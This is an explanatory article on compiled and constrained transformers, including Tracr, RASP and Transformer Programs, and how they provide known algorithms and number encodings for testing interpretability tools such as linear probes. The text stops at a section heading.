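# Transformers with known algorithms: ALTA, Transformer Programs and hand-set weights compared with Tracr

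## What a test network with a known algorithm must provide, and how a network can store a number

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, but nobody writes down the procedure those weights carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this procedure by working out which parts of the network compute what, and in what form they pass on the results. They have many tools for this, but when a tool returns an explanation of a trained network, there is usually no independent record of the true mechanism to check it against.

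One remedy is to build transformers whose algorithm is known beforehand. The standard example is Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind that turns a short human-written program into transformer weights. The result is called a compiled model, and none of its weights are learned from data. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. A compiled model provides ground truth, meaning certain knowledge of how the network computes its answer, so a tester can mark a tool's explanation right or wrong. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a "minimum bar". A tool that fails on a fully understood network has a fault, but one that passes may still fail on a language model.

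### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The network keeps one vector per token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. A later layer can use an earlier layer's result only if the earlier layer added it to the residual stream.

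Attention moves information between positions. At each position an attention head multiplies the vector by three matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of the positions it can see, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then adds the weighted average of the values, after one more matrix, to the residual stream at the query's position. With $x$ for the stacked vectors and $d_k$ for the length of a query, the output is

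$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)xW_V W_O .$$

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A circuit is the set of attention heads and MLP layers that carry out some computation, together with their connections.

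*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to these parts. Elementwise operations act on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. The `select` operation compares pairs of positions under a given rule and returns an attention pattern, a true/false table of which positions each position attends to. The `aggregate` operation averages a sequence over the selected positions, as an attention head does with its values.

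Suppose a program must report, at each position in the input "xax", what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Testing each token for "x" gives [1, 0, 1]. For each position, `select(indices, indices, <=)` selects that position and all earlier ones. `aggregate` then averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions, which gives [1, 1/2, 2/3].

That is a fraction, and many programs need a count. RASP therefore also has `selector_width`, which returns how many positions each row of the table selects. With the rule "same token", it gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 1] for "hello". The program specifies that the variable equals 2 at the letter l, but not how the residual stream represents that 2.

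### Four tests for a test network

The routes to networks with known algorithms differ in how much of the following they deliver.

1. Algorithm: the tester knows exactly which algorithm the network runs, on every input and not just on the inputs someone has tried.
2. Components: the tester knows which attention heads and MLP layers carry out each step. A tool that searches for circuits needs this as its answer key.
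3. Encoding: the tester knows how the residual stream stores each variable. A tool that reads variables out of activations needs this one.
4. Realism: the weights and activations resemble those of trained networks. Trained networks appear to use superposition, for example, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions. A network that reserves separate dimensions for every variable does not.

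Trying to meet the fourth requirement can easily mean failing the third. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting network into a smaller residual stream by training one projection matrix and freezing everything else. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. This was apparently because one variable, which had used a separate dimension for each value, was now stored as a number in a single dimension. The compiler's annotations could therefore no longer be relied on as ground truth for the compressed network.

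### Four ways to store a number

One-hot encoding gives each possible value its own dimension, then sets the stored value's dimension to 1 and the others to 0. If a count can be 1, 2 or 3, then 2 becomes (0, 1, 0). This suits a categorical variable, one with a fixed list of possible values. Scalar encoding stores the number as the size of the activation along one direction, so 2 lies twice as far out as 1. It is normally used for a numerical variable, one that holds a number.

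Layered encoding stores several values in the same direction at different scales, so the larger values must be removed before the smaller ones can be read. Periodic encoding places a number $n$ on a circle, at $(\cos(2\pi n/T), \sin(2\pi n/T))$, where $T$ is the period. With $T = 10$, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a point, so the circle stores only the last digit. Adding circles with other periods, or a scalar, resolves the ambiguity.

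These choices matter because the most common tool for finding variables is the linear probe, a linear model that researchers train to predict a variable from a network's activations. There are several kinds of linear probe, and they can give different results on the same activations.

Suppose a network stores the counts 1, 2 and 3 on one dimension, at $x = 1$, $x = 2$ and $x = 3$. Linear regression reads the count perfectly, since the answer is $x$. A three-class linear classifier also succeeds. Give the classes the scores $x - 0.5$, $2x - 2$ and $3x - 4.5$, and let the highest score win:

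| Stored value | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |

A yes/no linear probe for "the count equals 2" answers yes when $wx + b > 0$. To reject 1 and 3, it needs $w + b \le 0$ and $3w + b \le 0$. Averaging these gives $2w + b \le 0$, so the probe rejects 2 as well. If the three counts are equally common, its accuracy is at most two thirds, the same as always answering no. The three-class classifier can pick out 2 because its middle class wins on an interval with a boundary at each end, whereas the yes/no probe has only one boundary. A researcher who ran only the yes/no probe might conclude that the network does not represent the count. A probe with two ReLU units would correct this mistake, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ equals 1 at 2 and 0 at 1 and 3.

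Attention does not automatically space the counts evenly, either. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single softmax attention head that counts one kind of token. When the text contains only that kind of token, the count $n$ lands at $n/(n+\gamma)$ along a segment, where $\gamma$ is the attention weight on an end marker relative to one counted token. With $\gamma = 1$, the counts 1, 2 and 3 sit at 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Regression is no longer exact, but the three-class classifier still works because the counts stay in order. Layer normalization rescales each vector to a fixed length, so applying it after the head turns the count into an angle on an arc.

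In the second example, which is layered, a network stores two digits $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 9, as the single number $v = a + b/10$. Each value of $v$ determines both digits, so 3.7 can only mean 3 and 7. But no linear function $\alpha v + \beta$ returns $b$ for every pair. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 1) give $v = 0.1$ and $v = 1.1$, and both must return 1, which forces $\alpha = 0$. The function is then a constant and cannot return 0 when $b$ is 0. Over all hundred pairs, the best linear fit explains about 99% of the variance in $a$ and about 1% of the variance in $b$.

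Switching to a ten-class linear classifier hardly helps. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proved a bound for this arrangement. Such a classifier can cut a line into at most ten intervals, but $b$ runs from 0 to 9 ten times as $v$ increases. The bound limits accuracy to 19% here, compared with 10% for guessing. Reading $b$ requires rounding $v$ down to get $a$, then computing $10(v - a)$. A linear probe can't do the rounding because it is nonlinear.

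### Layered codes in small recurrent networks

Networks can learn layered codes in training. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to memorise and repeat up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. They used GRUs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and keep everything they retain in a single vector. In the smallest networks, with vectors of 48 or 64 dimensions, a token's place in the sequence set the scale at which the vector stored it. The token at the largest scale dominates the output. The network emits that token, receives it back as the next input and removes it from the vector, so the next token then dominates. Csordás and colleagues named these "onion" representations.

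Their main evidence is causal. They edited one token inside the stored vector by adding the difference between two token embeddings, scaled for that token's position, and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. At size 64 this worked 87% of the time, compared with 1% for the best edit that assumed separate linear subspaces. Linear and MLP probes also failed to decode the whole sequence at once, but probes that removed one token after another succeeded. The likely reason is that a 64-dimensional space lacks room for a separate direction for every pairing of symbol and position, which would take nearly 300 directions, while the onion needs 30.

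Networks of size 512 and 1,024 did learn separate linear subspaces. The onion edit also worked on these networks about 95% of the time, so its success alone does not rule out a linear code. Csordás and colleagues suspected that transformers could learn onions too but did not test this. Two years later, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) still listed the onion only for a GRU in its catalogue of known encodings. It lists circles and spirals for numbers and calendar terms in transformers.

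### How trained transformers store numbers

The spirals come from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers below 100 and modelled the activation for a number $a$ as a linear map of

$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

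with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. This is a scalar encoding and several periodic ones at once, which together trace a generalized helix. To check that the model uses it, they ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix fitted to the right one. In GPT-J this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, against 8.34 with the genuine activation and 3.09 with a polynomial fit. The helix did less well on division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, where a generic compression of the activations beat it, so there is probably further structure that it misses.

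Periodic codes are widespread. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) used probes built from sine waves to read numbers in ordinary prose from six models, with over 90% accuracy in most cases. Fu and colleagues found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, but also in the raw frequencies of number tokens in the training text, so a periodic pattern alone is weak evidence. One recurrent network they trained had a stronger period-10 signal than a comparable transformer, yet a linear probe for the last digit did no better than chance on it. The same probe scored 85 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

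*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study so far of how a network stores a count. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that mostly fits in six dimensions, so the encoding is not a scalar, even though linear regression predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Replacing the part of an activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues argue that 150 evenly spaced points in one dimension would need either tiny gaps or enormous magnitudes. A curve can also be rotated, which certain attention heads do to line up the current count with the line width.

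Some transformers can solve a counting task without keeping a running count. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to output one response token for each demonstration token they had seen. The recurrent networks kept a count and updated it. Transformers with one or two layers and no position information recomputed the quantity from the input tokens at every step. A RASP program that stores a count can give the same answers as one that doesn't, which is another reason to test the algorithm and the encoding separately.

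Two studies challenge the periodic picture. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) attributes 55–63% of the variation in distances between number representations to the logarithm of the number, and 8–15% to how many digits it has. This is weak evidence against circles, because the study would have checked for periodic structure only if the logarithmic and similar models had fitted badly, and they never did. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) present a more serious, causal challenge in *Beyond the Readout*. They located a 22-dimensional subspace in Gemma4-12B-it that controls the model's answers to two-digit sums. The 11 most periodic directions within it recovered 23% of the subspace's effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. A test network with tidy circles would therefore resemble the older Llama model much more than the newer Gemma model.

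## Tracr in 2023: the baseline and its number encodings

Tracr stores numbers much more simply than trained language models do. It has two encodings, one-hot and scalar, and whoever writes the program picks one for each variable. The main example of Lindner and colleagues is `frac_prevs`, the program for the running fraction of "x" tokens:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
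frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

### From program to weights

The compiler takes the program, a vocabulary and a maximum input length, and turns them into weights in six steps.

1. It traces the program into a graph. The inputs `tokens` and `indices` are the starting nodes, each operation is a further node, and the output is the last one.
2. It works out which values each node can take. If the vocabulary is "x" and "y" and the input has at most three tokens, `is_x` can be 0 or 1 and `frac_prevs` can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The list is always finite, though it sometimes includes values that never occur.
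3. It translates each node separately. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, and each `select` with its `aggregate` becomes an attention head. Tracr calculates these weights directly, with no training.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers. Attention and MLP layers alternate, and every block has to come after the blocks it depends on. Tracr uses rules of thumb here, so the network is sometimes deeper than necessary.
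5. It builds the residual stream. Every variable gets its own dimensions, at right angles to all the others, and keeps them from the first layer to the last.
6. It converts the result into ordinary weight matrices for a decoder-only transformer, the type behind GPT models.

Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft until the last step. Every dimension in Craft has a name, such as `tokens:x`, and a tester later uses these names as the answer key.

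In Lindner and colleagues' example, `frac_prevs` compiles to a network with a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions carry the input: five for positions, six for tokens (a, b, c, x, a padding token and a beginning-of-sequence token, or BOS) and one that always equals 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

On the input "xacx" the first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP layer writes a 1 into `is_x` at both x's. The second attention layer averages `is_x` over the current and earlier positions and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into `frac_prevs`. The last MLP layer does nothing. The two idle layers are there only because the architecture must alternate attention and MLP layers, but they help in testing circuit-finding tools, since any circuit that includes either of them is wrong. Conmy and colleagues used Tracr models in 2023 to evaluate one such tool.

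### What each encoding allows

One-hot encoding is the default, and the programmer has to mark a variable as numerical to get a scalar.

Sometimes only one encoding works. An attention head averages the values it reads, and the average of numbers is another number, so `frac_prevs` has to be numerical. The average of two different one-hot vectors, say (1, 0) and (0, 1), is (1/2, 1/2), which represents neither value. A head can therefore carry a categorical variable only if it never attends to more than one token at a time. Some programs that break this rule still compile and then give wrong answers without warning. Tracr includes a validator that can catch them, and it is worth running before using a compiled model as ground truth.

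Queries and keys, on the other hand, must be categorical. Suppose the query is a one-hot vector with its 1 in place $i$ and the key has its 1 in place $j$. The attention score is then

$$e_i^\top W e_j = W_{ij},$$

so the matrix can simply be the truth table of the comparison. For `<=` on five positions, it is a five-by-five grid of ones and zeros. Scalars don't allow this. If one dimension holds the query $q$ and another holds the key $k$, the most general score is $aqk + bq + ck + d$. For a fixed query this is a straight line in $k$, so its highest point is at the smallest or the largest key, and no query could pick out the middle one of three. The yes/no probe for "the count equals 2" fails for the same reason.

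Tracr then multiplies the scores by 100 to make the softmax behave almost like hard attention, which attends only to the selected positions. A selected token scores 100 and an unselected one scores 0. The BOS token normally scores 50, so it gets about $e^{-50}$ times the weight of a selected token. If the program selects no token, BOS has the highest score and gets almost all the weight, and the head returns a default value. BOS is needed for this case because RASP allows empty selections, but softmax weights must sum to 1.

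In Tracr, an MLP layer is a lookup table for categorical variables. A function of two variables needs a hidden unit for every pair of values, so two variables with 20 values each need 400 units. The ALTA paper, which describes a later compiler, criticised Tracr for relying on such tables.

An MLP that reads a numerical variable first sorts the number into buckets, one for each value that Tracr expects, and then outputs the right answer for that bucket. Two ReLU units are enough to make the boundary between two buckets. For a large number $N$,

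$$\mathrm{ReLU}(N(x-t)+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(N(x-t))$$

is 0 when $x$ is clearly below $t$ and 1 when $x$ is at or above it. Adding up such steps, each multiplied by a suitable height, gives any function of the listed values.

Buckets absorb small numerical errors, but they also give the function zero slope around each expected value. A tool that measures a variable's influence by gradients, or how much the output changes when the variable changes very slightly, would therefore find no influence even if the variable fully determines the output. Replacing the value with a different one would reveal the influence.

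### How Tracr counts

Since softmax weights always sum to 1, an attention head can average but it can't add up. Tracr's `selector_width`, the operation that counts selected positions, gets around this with the BOS token. The head attends to the $w$ selected positions and also to BOS, all with equal weight. The value it reads is 1 at BOS and 0 everywhere else, so the average is

$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}.$$

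The network stores the count as a reciprocal for one step, and the next MLP layer then recovers it as $w = 1/x - 1$.

The head that Shaffy and colleagues analysed uses nearly the same mechanism, except that it records the share of attention that goes to the counted tokens rather than the share left for BOS, as Tracr's does.

A linear regression fitted at that step to the counts 1, 2 and 3, each equally common, gives $w \approx 4.79 - 7.71x$:

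| Count $w$ | Stored value | Count according to the regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.86 |

The regression explains 96% of the variance, and rounding its answers gives the right count every time, so a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network stores the count as an ordinary scalar. With counts from 1 to 10, the regression explains only 79% of the variance and predicts −0.7 for a count of 1 and 7.8 for a count of 10. The stored values also get closer together as the count grows. 1/2 and 1/3 are far apart, but the values for counts of 99 and 100 differ by only about 0.0001.

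A three-class linear classifier still gets 1, 2 and 3 right, because the reciprocals put the counts in reverse order. The yes/no probe for 2 still fails, because the value for 2, 1/3, lies between the other two.

The program `sort_unique` sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each token, it counts how many tokens are smaller, and this count, `target_pos`, is the token's place in the sorted list. On the input 3, 5, 4, 2 the counts are 1, 3, 2, 0, so the first attention layer writes 1/2, 1/4, 1/3, 1. The MLP layer turns these into one-hot vectors, which the second attention layer needs as keys to move each token to its place. After this MLP layer, all three probes succeed, and the yes/no probe only has to read one dimension.

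However, the reciprocal has its own dimension, and nothing erases it at the ordinary token positions, so the residual stream then contains the count twice. A probe can find either copy, but after the MLP layer has read the reciprocal, only editing the one-hot copy can change the output. `selector_width` is therefore a good small test of whether a tool can distinguish information the network uses from information that is merely present.

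Tracr's scalars are often fractions too. In the program `pair_balance`, which checks parentheses, one head averages an indicator for "(", another averages one for ")", and an MLP subtracts the second average from the first. The program therefore stores one unclosed parenthesis as 1 after "(", as 1/3 after "(()" and as 1/5 after "(()()". A probe for the number of unclosed parentheses would do badly on this dimension unless it also used the position.

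Tracr has no periodic encoding. A programmer could imitate one by computing a cosine and a sine as two numerical variables, but attention could not match on them, so the network could not use this circular encoding the way trained models appear to.

### Compression and the compiler's labels

Lindner and colleagues compressed `frac_prevs` as well as the sorting network. In each case, every layer reads from and writes to the smaller residual stream through the same trained matrix. Training minimised the difference between the compressed and original networks' final outputs plus the squared difference between their outputs at each layer. The layer-by-layer term was meant to keep the compressed network's computation the same as the original's.

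For `frac_prevs` this worked down to about 6 dimensions without loss of performance. Because Lindner and colleagues knew what each original dimension meant, they could also see how an eight-dimensional version represented them. The three variables that matter, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly had separate dimensions. The dimensions for a, b and c were gone, since the program doesn't distinguish between those tokens. The five position dimensions overlapped, which does little harm because only one of them is active at a time. This is the kind of superposition researchers had previously studied in much smaller networks. `is_x` and `tokens:x` also overlapped in part, presumably because they carry almost the same information.

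In the compressed `sort_unique`, `target_pos` apparently switched from one-hot to scalar encoding, but the compiler's labels still describe the one-hot version, which has six directions, one for each value from 0 to 5. A tester who trusts the labels will therefore mark a tool wrong if it correctly reports a scalar, and right if it reports six separate features. Checking the network's answers doesn't reveal the problem, since they are nearly all correct. The low cosine similarity between layer outputs does reveal it, but doesn't show which label is wrong. Lindner and colleagues identified the label only by inspecting the outputs layer by layer.

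It is also discouraging that this happened under tight restrictions, with only one trainable matrix and an explicit penalty for changing the layer outputs. Lindner and colleagues mention looser schemes, such as using a different matrix for each layer or training the other weights as well. These might produce more realistic networks, but would also leave them freer to depart from the program. The public release doesn't include the training code, so anyone who wants to try these schemes will have to write it.

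### Stated limits

Tracr's networks have no layer normalization, which most trained transformers use. This is a serious omission for research on number encodings, because layer normalization can turn a count from a distance along a line into an angle. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, compared the weights of Tracr's networks with those of trained networks.

RASP programs also return one definite answer, while a language model returns a probability for every possible next token. Many circuits found in language models make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less. Lindner and colleagues say that neither RASP nor Tracr can express this kind of computation, at least without an extension. RASP attention is all-or-nothing, so a program cannot attend strongly to one token and weakly to another.

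The original RASP also lets a program select positions where condition A *or* condition B holds, which Tracr mostly does not allow. Adding the two truth tables gives a score of 2 where both conditions hold, 1 where only one does and 0 where neither does. This works for *and*, because a BOS score of 1.5 separates the 2s from the rest. For *or*, positions scoring 1 and 2 should get equal weight, but after Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, any positions scoring 2 get virtually all the attention. Lindner and colleagues proved that when the two conditions use separate variables, no single head can compute *or* except in very restricted cases.

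A programmer can still get the same effect by first merging variables into pairs, but this takes extra MLP blocks, and a pair of ten-valued variables needs 100 dimensions. If the compiler merged variables automatically, selections in the program would no longer correspond one-to-one with attention heads. That correspondence is a large part of what makes Tracr useful for testing circuit finders.

Most of these limits make Tracr an easy test, so passing it is only a minimum requirement. But Lindner and colleagues also point out that a method might rely on something that real models have and compiled models lack. Such a method could fail on Tracr and still be useful. The gradient tool that finds no slope inside a bucket may be an example, so a failure should be explained before it is counted against the tool.

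### How legible the weights are

Tracr also aligns its variables with individual dimensions of the residual stream, so one can almost read the program from the activations. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) showed in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* that a neural network can recover the program from the weights alone.

They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each one with Tracr. They left out programs with more than two operations that combine two variables, because these could take minutes to compile, probably partly because of the lookup tables for pairs of values. Most programs took less than a second. They then trained a transformer, modelled on OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser, to write out the program from the weight matrices, without any data from running the compiled networks.

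Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 further programs in two ways. In the first, it predicted each piece of code given the correct preceding code. In the second, the preceding code was its own earlier output.

| Result | With the correct preceding code | With its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Computes the same function | 41% | 73% |

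The abstract reports exact recovery for more than 30% of programs and functional equivalence for more than 70%, but these figures come from different columns. The second column, which applies to someone who has only the weights, shows 26% exact recovery and 73% functional equivalence.

Functional equivalence is also easier to achieve than it sounds. In a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60% gave the same outputs on 1,000 test inputs as at least one other program in the sample. The figure for identical programs, however, may understate how well the decompiler works, because two different programs can compile to the same weights, and no decompiler could then determine which one was the original.

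Despite these reservations, recovering a working program from raw weights nearly three times out of four is a strong result, and nobody can do anything comparable for a trained language model. Thurnherr and Riesen attribute much of the difference to the weights. Tracr's matrices are mostly zeros in regular patterns, while training produces dense matrices with no visible structure. Their decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled. An interpretability tool could likewise score well on Tracr models by exploiting the zeros and the neat alignment, but be useless on a trained network.

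Part of this is easy to fix. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream so that each variable is spread over many dimensions. If the tester keeps the rotation matrix, every label remains exact, which is a clear advantage over compression. But rotation preserves angles, so the variables would still be at right angles to one another, without the overlap that trained networks appear to have.

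## Transformer Programs in 2023: training a network that can be rewritten as code

Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler could only predict a program from finished weights. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) makes prediction unnecessary by restricting the network before training, so that any weights it learns correspond to a program. This is roughly Tracr in reverse. The network, called a Transformer Program, learns its weights from training data by gradient descent, and fixed rules then convert them to Python. Transformer Programs are useful for testing interpretability tools because their algorithms are learned rather than chosen by a person, yet every step is recorded in the code.

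### The constraints on the weights

The residual stream holds a list of named variables. It starts with two categorical variables, `tokens` and `positions`. Every categorical variable has $k$ possible values and is stored as a one-hot vector in its own block of $k$ dimensions. An ordinary layer can add its output to dimensions already in use, but here each attention head or MLP appends its output as a new block and leaves the old blocks unchanged. A network with $L$ layers of $H$ categorical heads, and no MLPs, therefore ends with $(2 + LH)k$ dimensions. Appending is equivalent to adding into dimensions that held only zeros, so one could still write the network with an ordinary residual stream.

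A head also cannot read a mixture of everything in the stream. It has three gates, for its query, its key and its value, and each gate picks one variable. If the stream holds $m$ categorical variables, a gate is a one-hot vector $(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m)$, and the matrix that reads from the stream is

$$W = [\pi_1 I_k;\ \dots;\ \pi_m I_k]^\top ,$$

where $I_k$ is the $k \times k$ identity matrix. The chosen variable passes through unchanged, and zeros block the rest.

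The head then compares queries with keys using a predicate matrix, a $k \times k$ grid of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row. Each row is a rule of the form "a query with value $a$ matches keys with value $b$". Because each row has only one 1, a single predicate matrix cannot express "less than or equal to", a limitation that matters for sorting. Tracr's truth tables can express it because they allow any number of ones in a row.

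When several positions hold the matching value, a categorical head uses hard attention to copy from only the closest one. Friedman and colleagues implement this by multiplying each match by a factor that falls from 1 for a neighbouring position to $1/N$ at distance $N$, the length of the sequence. A query's own position also gets $1/N$, so a token attends to itself only when nothing else matches. If there is no match, the head attends to the BOS token. Copying from a single position keeps the output a one-hot vector, which is also why Tracr restricts heads with categorical values.

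MLP layers become lookup tables. Each MLP reads two variables and outputs one new categorical variable. The MLP is a small network with real-valued weights and one hidden layer, and its output is rounded to a one-hot vector. Two categorical inputs with $k$ values each have only $k^2$ possible combinations, or 64 for $k = 8$, so the extraction procedure runs the MLP on all of them and records the outputs.

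### Training a network made of discrete choices

Gradient descent works by changing weights in small amounts, but a gate that selects either `tokens` or `positions` has no intermediate setting. Trying every combination of gates and predicate matrices is infeasible, because even a network with two layers, one head per layer and $k = 10$ has about $2 \times 10^{22}$ of them.

Friedman and colleagues therefore learn a probability distribution over the discrete weights. Each gate has $m$ adjustable parameters, one per variable it could select, and each row of a predicate matrix has $k$. Together these parameters, $\Phi$, define a distribution $p(\theta \mid \Phi)$ over complete sets of discrete weights $\theta$. Training minimises the expected prediction error of a network drawn from that distribution:

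$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \Phi)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{w, y}\left[-\log p(y \mid w; \theta)\right]\right],$$

where $w$ is an input and $y$ the correct output. In practice they estimate the outer average from a single draw at each training step.

The draw itself still has to respond smoothly to $\Phi$. Gumbel-Softmax, a standard technique for this problem, adds random noise $g_i$ to the parameter $\phi_i$ of each option, divides by a temperature $\tau$ and applies softmax:

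$$\tilde{\pi}_i = \frac{\exp((\phi_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\phi_j + g_j)/\tau)} .$$

Suppose `tokens` scores 1.0 and `positions` scores 0.7 after the noise is added. At $\tau = 3$ the gate reads a blend of 52.5% `tokens` and 47.5% `positions`. At $\tau = 0.01$ it reads `tokens` with a negligible amount of `positions`. The temperature falls geometrically from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, reaching about 0.17 halfway through. Training handles the choice of a single position in hard attention in the same way.

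After training, the procedure picks the most probable option for every gate and predicate row, switches to true hard attention and prints the result as Python. Each head becomes a function with an `if` branch for each query value, or for each group of query values that share a rule. Only the final linear classifier stays continuous. It adds up a learned score for each possible answer, so the network's full algorithm is the Python code plus a table of real numbers.

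### A program with two heads

The simplest example has two layers with one head each and no MLPs. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. If that letter has appeared before, the network must output the number that followed it. If not, it must output a special "unknown" token. The task uses four letters and four numbers, and sequences have up to ten tokens. Friedman and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest test loss, which had perfect accuracy on held-out sequences.

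In the extracted program, the first head reads `positions` for both query and key, and its rule matches each position with the one before. It copies the token it finds there. The second head reads `tokens` as its query and the first head's output as its key, so a letter matches any position that comes straight after the same letter. On "a1b2b2a" the variables are:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
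|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | BOS | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Output of head 1 | BOS | BOS | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |
| Output of head 2 | BOS | BOS | BOS | BOS | BOS | 2 | BOS | 1 |

The query at position 7 is "a". Head 1 wrote "a" only at position 2, so head 2 copies the token there, 1, which is correct. The network can only attend backwards, so head 2 finds no match for the first "b", at position 3, and attends to BOS instead. The classifier can translate BOS into "unknown". Interpretability researchers had already found this two-step arrangement, known as an induction head, in ordinary language models.

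The extracted code also has an odd rule for position 9, which selects position 0 where the pattern would call for position 8. This is harmless because position 9 can only be the last letter of the longest possible sequence, and no query depends on what head 1 writes there. But a tool that reported "head 1 always copies the previous token" would be slightly wrong, and a tester could prove it from the code. Accidents like this are rare in human-written programs but probably common in trained networks.

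### How a Transformer Program counts

Everything so far is categorical. For counting, Friedman and colleagues add one numerical variable to the input, `ones`, which equals 1 at every position, and a second kind of attention head. Like a categorical head, a numerical head reads a categorical query and key and has one match per row of its predicate matrix. But it doesn't choose between the matching positions. It adds up their values:

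$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j} S_{ij}\,\text{var}[j],$$

where $S_{ij}$ is 1 if position $j$ matches the query at position $i$ and 0 otherwise. If the value variable is `ones`, the sum is the number of matches.

This builds RASP's `selector_width` into the architecture. If the predicate matrix pairs each token with itself, the head computes Weiss and colleagues' histogram, which gives the number of times each token occurs in the input. On "abbc" it outputs 1, 2, 2, 1.

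An ordinary attention head can only average values, so it can't directly count matching positions, because the average of a row of ones is 1 however many positions match. Lindner and colleagues got around this by having the head also attend to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, then recovering the count from the reciprocal of that token's attention weight.

| Matching positions | Softmax average of `ones` | Tracr's head, with BOS | Transformer Program head |
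|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 3 |

A Transformer Program encodes a count as a scalar, with values evenly spaced along one dimension. This suits linear regression but not a yes/no probe for a middle value. Tracr's sorting network also has a one-hot copy of the count, but a Transformer Program has one only if an MLP has learned it.

All numbers in the program are whole and bounded. A first-layer count lies between 0 and the maximum input length $N$. A head in a later layer can sum these counts. If both heads match equal tokens, "abbc" gives counts of 1, 2, 2, 1 and then sums of 1, 4, 4, 1. Such a sum is at most $N^2$. These bounds make it possible to extract a numerical MLP as a lookup table. With $N = 8$, a table over two first-layer counts needs $9 \times 9 = 81$ entries, and one over two second-layer sums can need $65 \times 65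 = 4{,}225$.

One of the learned programs, for the double histogram task, shows what such a table can look like. For each token, the network must report how many different tokens occur equally often, so the answer for "abbc" is 2, 1, 1, 2. A numerical head counts each token, and an MLP then outputs 4 if the count is 0 or 1, and 0 if it is larger. These outputs are category labels rather than quantities. The classifier uses 4 to favour answers above 1, and 0 to favour answers of 1 or 2. This is sensible because few different tokens can each occur several times in a short sequence. A tester should therefore name this variable "occurs more than once".

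The classifier can also use a count directly. It multiplies the count by a separate real-valued weight for each possible answer and adds each product to that answer's score. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) traces such code line by line. `ones` can supply the constant terms. The three-class classifier that separates the scalar counts 1, 2 and 3 uses the same kind of readout, so a histogram program can count correctly and give the right answer without turning the count into categories.

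### What the summing head means for testing tools

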